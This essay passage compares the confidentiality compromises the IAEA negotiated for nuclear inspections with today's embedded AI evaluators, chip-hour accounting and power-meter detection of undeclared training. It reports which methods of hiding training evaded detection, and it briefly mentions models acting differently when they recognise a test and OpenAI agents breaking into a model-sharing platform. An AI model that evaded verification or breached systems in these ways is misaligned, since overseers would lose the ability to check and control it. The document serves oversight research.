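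In January 1997 Germany proposed the text that became the basis for agreement. Notice would normally be 24 hours, but on a site where inspectors were already working the agency could shorten it to two hours or less. Japan accepted less than two hours only in exceptional circumstances, such as a "hot pursuit". The Secretariat thought this sounded too dramatic and wanted to include the ordinary case of an inspector seeing something he did not understand. Under the final text, the agency decides which circumstances are exceptional.

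Two hours gave an owner time to cover a machine, as it did at centrifuge plants, and the next part of the bargain allowed owners to do so.

### Managed access

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access, which lets it shroud equipment or restrict the inspectors' route as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The article allows this to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

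A hypothetical company winds carbon-fibre tubes in a building on a nuclear site. The IAEA wants to know whether anybody is testing centrifuges there with uranium, and the company wants to hide the controls of its winding machine. It could cover the controls with a sheet and mark out a path for the inspectors. They would still see the rest of the room, carry a radiation detector through it and wipe surfaces for uranium particles. If the sheet hid something large enough to be a row of centrifuges, they could ask to view it from another side.

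Germany wanted the protocol's article on managed access to protect proliferation-sensitive information as well as trade secrets. Its delegate praised the old agreement between the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany to keep centrifuge technology classified, calling it one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. He proposed making managed access compulsory because the protocol extended safeguards into new areas. The Secretariat would not force states to use managed access, but the committee added protecting proliferation-sensitive information to the permitted reasons for using it.

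Germany also proposed protecting anything "classified". The Netherlands objected that a government could then hide anything by classifying it. Germany said it would reconsider if the text covered security, and the Dutch argument prevailed. The United States also wanted a short list of permitted reasons for managed access, so that it would not undermine the whole agreement.

The negotiators let the state determine which information is commercially sensitive and the IAEA determine what its inspectors must do to give credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If the two conflict, the agency's decision takes priority under the text. The state still controls physical access, but this is a real improvement on arguing about whether inspectors may leave a strategic point, because the argument is now about how they can answer a particular question.

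The Secretariat wanted states to name in advance the places where they might restrict access, which had worked well in the trials. Germany, Belgium and South Korea opposed requiring this, and the final text makes it optional. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record to explain how a state and the agency would agree on arrangements within two hours for a room the state had not named in advance. A government could use the negotiation to delay inspectors, whether its secret was commercial or military.

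### Protecting what the agency learns

Under the protocol, the IAEA would hold more information in Vienna, so there would be more to steal. Its founding statute already forbade staff to disclose industrial secrets, and new recruits took an oath of service. The agency treated safeguards information as confidential and limited it to those who needed it for their work. Japan thought these rules too vague for the larger files. At the first meetings in July 1996, its delegate pointed out that the draft protocol provided for a "stringent regime" with no details of how it would work, while the Chemical Weapons Convention had an entire annex on confidentiality.

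Japan then supplied most of the outline of Article 15. It requires the agency to have general principles and measures for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that bind its staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the system and review it periodically. The rules cover information from the older agreements as well as from the protocol, because Germany and others insisted on it.

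Penalties caused more difficulty, because the threat of dismissal does little to deter a dishonest inspector who has already left for a better-paid job. Brazil raised the problem of prosecuting former inspectors, and the Secretariat said it was considering penalty clauses modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as an offence under its own secrecy laws.

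This idea was already familiar to Germany from the Euratom treaty, which obliges member states to treat such leaks as offences and to prosecute them on request. German firms therefore had stronger legal protection against Euratom inspectors than against IAEA inspectors. Article 15 did not close that gap, because it requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches but does not require any state to prosecute. South Korea's suggestion of an independent commission to monitor the inspectors also failed.

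The Secretariat resisted writing the practical measures into the protocol because it expected to keep improving them. It sent the Board papers on the system in 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2002, one of which included notices reminding staff of their obligations. Flexibility makes sense for locks and computers, but it leaves companies relying on rules that the agency writes and enforces for itself.

Both countries accepted the new terms. Japan signed its protocol in December 1998 and brought it into force a year later, according to Ichimasa (2006), in *Japan and the International Efforts on Non-Proliferation*, and then encouraged others, including Iran, to follow. Germany's took effect in 2004, along with those of its European Union partners. By March 2009, 90 parties to the NPT had a protocol in force, but states remain free to refuse one. Rosenthal and colleagues list six non-nuclear-weapon states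 with more than one nuclear facility that had not brought one into force by that date: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. The 1971 access rules still applied in those countries.

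## How far do these remedies answer AI developers' objections to inspection?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publicly accept that outsiders should check their work, but they worry about what information the outsiders will take away. A West German fuel manufacturer would have recognized this objection in 1967. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic has since made a similar argument openly.

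### What could an evaluator carry off?

Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are the most obvious target for industrial spies. A model often has hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without paying to develop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, also lists algorithms, training data and users' data among the industry's highly sensitive information.

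Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a broader account. It says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Compute is the computing power used to train a model, so even the size of a training run can be a secret.

Research results are harder to guard, because the valuable part may be very short. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

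A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might leave commercial secrets unpublished but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

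Anthropic's argument is also partly about public safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to "pace the frontier", and if very fast progress is dangerous, then results that speed up every developer are dangerous too. Owners of centrifuge designs could also cite both commercial interest and public safety. In both cases, an outsider cannot easily tell which reason matters more to the owner.

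White's letter mentions no evaluator who leaked a secret. Germany and Japan cited no such case against the IAEA in 1996 either, but by then the agency had been inspecting for more than thirty years. Evaluators have worked inside AI companies for a few months, so their clean record is much weaker evidence.

### What may evaluators see today?

Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study of research speed for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and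 headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR could still criticize Anthropic in public after reading a private version of the company's risk report, and that access helped it to do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

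The redactions were a bigger problem in the study of research speed. METR could publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might have interpreted it differently, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine it.

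OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what that team may publish.

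| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the study of research speed | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | How far AI speeds up research | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| What the company may cut, or ask to cut | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
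| What the evaluator may still disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods" that can delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

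The companies entered into all these arrangements by choice. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead lets a public authority demand access. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or if it needs to investigate serious risks across the Union. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and to request only data that is strictly necessary, much as paragraphs 5 and 8 of the 1971 model agreement bind the IAEA. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine a developer for refusing access.

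### Who picks the evaluators, and what binds them?

OpenAI can refuse an evaluator, as a state can refuse an IAEA inspector. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval in advance, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This protects the inspected party better than the 1971 rule did. A government that kept refusing inspectors could be referred to the IAEA's Board, whereas Transluce can take a dispute only to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

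The right to refuse an inspector is useful only if other suitable inspectors are available. The IAEA had 12 inspectors in 1967, and AI evaluation also draws on a small pool of people. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges uses this to question METR's independence, but it also bears on secrecy, since an evaluator with friends at a rival company might accidentally reveal confidential information.

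According to Reuters, the companies have considered two precautions. Their own employees would watch the evaluators at work, as a state's officials may accompany IAEA inspectors. An evaluator placed at one company also could not work at another at the same time. This ban would have to apply to individual evaluators rather than their organizations, because METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

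OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods. These address a problem the Additional Protocol left open, that inspectors can leave for better-paid jobs. If evaluators could not join a rival company for a year, what they remembered would lose some of its value because the field moves so fast. But a long ban would discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

Confidentiality rules also have to protect the evaluator's own files. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers systematically probed its infrastructure and tried once, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses. Rafael Grossi described a similar danger when he complained that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents.

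Evaluators can also make the company they inspect safer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reported, found several new vulnerabilities. A nuclear fuel manufacturer had little reason to expect similar help from an IAEA inspector.

Most of today's AI contracts have no equivalent of the 1971 exception that lets the IAEA share specific information with its Board. Byrne's proposal that Anthropic show his committee the evidence in confidence would create a similar exception. OpenAI has agreed to a narrower one, under which Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Foundation's safety committee. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the organization under inspection.

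### Does it help to keep the files indoors?

The model safeguards agreement lets inspectors study a sensitive drawing on the state's premises, and AI companies have adopted the same idea. Transluce, for example, will use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices.

This protects weights well. A model with 480 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 480 gigabytes, which nobody can memorize or copy out by hand. If the devices cannot send data outside or write to a portable drive, an evaluator can work with the model for months without being able to take a copy away.

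Working on the premises does much less to protect ideas. An engineer who glanced at a drawing of a dissolver would probably forget most of the dimensions, but an evaluator might need only one sentence to reveal that a certain kind of training data works unexpectedly well. A rival with enough chips could test this within days. For results like the ones Anthropic redacted, the method therefore adds little protection beyond the evaluator's promise not to disclose them.

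### Where would an AI strategic point be?

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its public release, using the final checkpoint, which is the version saved at the end of training. This kind of testing is the closest AI evaluation has come to inspection at a strategic point, because the evaluator questions the finished model and learns little about how the company made it.

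Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, the risk may depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. This happened well before any final checkpoint existed. Inspectors at Tuwaitha had a similar problem because the secret work went on outside the buildings they checked.

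Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its example is still a good one, but it does not show that evaluators need to see everything. They could instead have access at several agreed points during training. METR's planned work at OpenAI looks like this. METR will sample checkpoints and records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

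Other researchers would put the strategic points around the computers. Large models need thousands of specialized chips for months, and chips are easier to count than ideas. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and divided the job into four checks:

1. Did the company do the work it declared?
2. Does that work obey the rules?
3. Did the declared computers do anything else on a large scale?
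4. Are there large clusters of chips that nobody declared?

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something close to the Karlsruhe box. Devices at the edge of a cluster would record all data going in and out and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector could keep the hashes without being able to read the data, and later use them to check that the company had not rewritten its records. The proposal supplies evidence for the first and third checks. It does not address hidden clusters, just as the material accounts at declared plants could not have revealed Tarmiya.

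Imai's idea of dividing the fuel cycle into building blocks has an AI counterpart too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a provider to adapt a proprietary model. The system divides the model's layers into blocks, records what passes between them and gives the customer hashes of those records. The customer can then pick any block and have a secure processor repeat its calculation. If the results match, the customer knows the provider did that part honestly, without having seen the model.

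Hashes could also prove that the model a company deploys is the one evaluators tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a secure processor to hash the model's weights during the test and again at deployment. If the hashes match, the test results still apply, somewhat as an intact seal lets a nuclear inspector rely on the last measurement. The paper estimates that this method is one to four years from being ready.

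### Can a power meter catch hidden training?

The least intrusive instrument is probably an electricity meter. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in step, so their power use rises and falls with each round of calculation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a program to track this rhythm and tested it on simulated data from a whole data centre. With a meter that took two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator was not hiding them, and raised a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

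Of the eight ways to hide training that were then tested, only one worked. An operator who drastically varied the amount of work in each round could hide up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, and in small-scale tests this method required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. These figures are encouraging, but a real data centre may be noisier than a simulated one, and its operator would not be limited to the eight methods tested.

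*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test on real hardware. The researchers recorded 23.4 hours of the current that an AI chip drew and taught a program to recognise permitted work. The program then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals that contained forbidden training, including training hidden in five ways.

The weak point was the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while the researchers were making that recording, the program could treat training as normal and later fail to flag it. As with the sealed reference photographs at centrifuge plants, the comparison is only as reliable as the original. A remote meter therefore still requires a visit, because an AI inspector would need to be present, or have trusted equipment there, when the reference recording was made.

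### A worked account of chip-hours

Detecting a forbidden activity is easier than accounting for all the computing a company did. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this accounting that works much like a nuclear material balance.

A hypothetical company has 10,000 chips, each theoretically capable of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. It declares that the chips spent 90 days training one model and did nothing else. Meters show that all the chips were active throughout, for a total of 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The model has 480 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the company declares 6 × 480 billion × 10 trillion = 2.88 × 10²⁵ operations.

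Chips never reach their theoretical speed in practice. If the inspectors assume that an efficient training run achieves 40 per cent of it, the formula gives:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × efficiency)

= 2.88 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 20 million

That leaves 1.6 million chip-hours, or 7.4 per cent, unexplained. The account would look the same whether the company used them for a secret project or its engineers reached an efficiency of only 37 per cent, in which case the declared run would have used every chip-hour.

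A kilogram of plutonium is the same amount in any plant, but Baker and colleagues report that a chip's efficiency can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. If the inspectors in the example cautiously assumed 45 per cent, the gap would grow to 3.8 million chip-hours, and an honest company would have even more to explain. The RAND paper suggests that inspectors could compare the pattern of power use with the declared work, or help the company run its chips more efficiently.

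The size of the cluster also matters. The missing 1.6 million chip-hours equal about 740 chips running for 90 days, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues regard as large-scale use. In a cluster of a million chips, the same 7.4 per cent would be 74,000 chips. Inspectors at big plutonium plants face the same difficulty.

Inspectors must also check that the declared training took place. They could divide the run into 1,000 segments and repeat 60 of them, chosen at random, starting from the company's saved checkpoints. If the company had invented 50 segments, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. But repeating 6 per cent of the run would take 1.2 million chip-hours, so they would need more than 550 chips of their own for the same 90 days.

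The figures in the account are also valuable secrets because they reveal the size of the model, the amount of data and the efficiency of the company's engineers. A rival could use this information much as a fuel manufacturer could use a competitor's scrap rate. Anthropic considers compute information commercially sensitive, so it would presumably object to handing over the figures.

### Managed access by machine

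Managed access under the Additional Protocol lets inspectors get an answer without seeing the secret. Some technical proposals for AI would use computers to do the same. In the chip-hour example, the company could load its weights, data and records into a small computing centre that both sides had physically secured. The inspectors' program would run there, and only the verdict would come out.

A hundred pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most 100 bits of information, whereas the 480 gigabytes of weights contain nearly four trillion. The company would still have to read the inspectors' program before it runs, because a single bit is enough to reveal whether the company uses a particular training method.

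Some AI chips already offer a limited version called Confidential Computing, which uses hardware features to let a program use encrypted data without showing it to the other party. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the British government's AI Security Institute used the technology for confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but they expect that hackers could break current versions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hypothetical chips that could confirm that a training run met certain rules without revealing how much data or compute it used.

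None of this is ready for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get round checks built into or around chips until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. West Germany similarly won a reference to automated safeguards in 1967, before anyone had built the instruments.

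Human evaluators already work under a kind of managed access, but AI companies have kept the final say over access, which in nuclear inspections the protocol gives to the IAEA. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal within OpenAI, and its only other recourse is its right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publishing puts some pressure on OpenAI because a refusal looks bad, but readers cannot know what the evaluators would have found.

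### What if only the leaders volunteer?

The leading AI companies have volunteered for inspection, as the United States did in 1967. In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, and Altman soon did the same. An earlier exercise spread the burden of inspection more evenly. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access in February and March to assess the risks from AI agents used inside their companies.

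METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies in that exercise had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The spring report examined whether a company's agents might misbehave, which a company can often discuss without helping its competitors. The November study, by contrast, examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving and why, which rivals would like to know.

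A company can also withdraw what it has offered. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. The United States has a similar freedom under its voluntary offer agreement. But American plants mattered little to the nuclear system, which depended on binding inspections elsewhere, while most of the access AI evaluators have is voluntary.

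This is the basis of Gyges's main complaint. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and Gyges replies that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Funding is also a problem, because Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. The NPT also lets members leave, as North Korea did in 2003, but it requires them to announce their departure publicly three months in advance.

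### When the secret is the danger

The nuclear audit works because removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left there. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals untouched, so every account of chips, electricity and operations still balances. AI inspectors can therefore use an audit to verify what a company did with its computers, but not that nobody else has the model.

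A leak of model weights is also harder to repair, because a thief with enough chips could start using the copied model the same day. Pakistan needed years and many suppliers to turn Khan's centrifuge designs into a working plant. AI companies therefore have a better case than the fuel manufacturers of 1967 for keeping inspectors away from their most valuable asset, at least where a test can run without anyone handling the weights.

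These remedies answer the objections less well when the evidence of danger is itself the secret. Inspectors in a centrifuge hall can learn most of what they need from the pipes, but someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerously speeding up AI research has to look at the research. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information relevant to a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

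*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without being as capable as the people who enriched it, while someone testing an AI model's capabilities may have to be as capable as the model. If testers are not, the paper warns, an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the measurements that make it credible.

Measuring compute avoids some of this difficulty, because counting chip-hours requires no special insight into what a model can do. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on operations may not capture the harm a government wants to prevent. Inspectors may learn less about the danger from rules that are easier to check without seeing secrets. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoided this conflict because the amount of plutonium was both easy to state and closely related to the danger.

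### Who thinks the precedent still helps?

Several proposals for international AI agreements draw on these remedies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the 1971 clause on commercial and industrial secrets as a precedent for its own confidentiality article. The commentary also mentions criminal penalties for staff who leak, but the model agreement contains none. Euratom's treaty, which requires member states to prosecute such leaks, would have been a better precedent.

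*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a "vital role model" and lists its inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Many of these tools became important only after the failure in Iraq, so an AI agreement that copied only the 1971 rules would leave them out.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more cautious. It treats inspections of data centres as a long-term goal, noting that the model agreement came more than a decade after the IAEA's founding. It proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, in ways that protect trade secrets. It also presents the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol that they feared would expose their trade secrets. The convention still has no such protocol, whereas the nuclear industry's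 objection led to negotiated limits on inspection.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs of measuring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do, so that the devices need not transmit anything. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions. These measures would answer the fear, shared by AI companies and the nuclear firms of 1967, that an instrument installed to check on them might also be used to spy on them.
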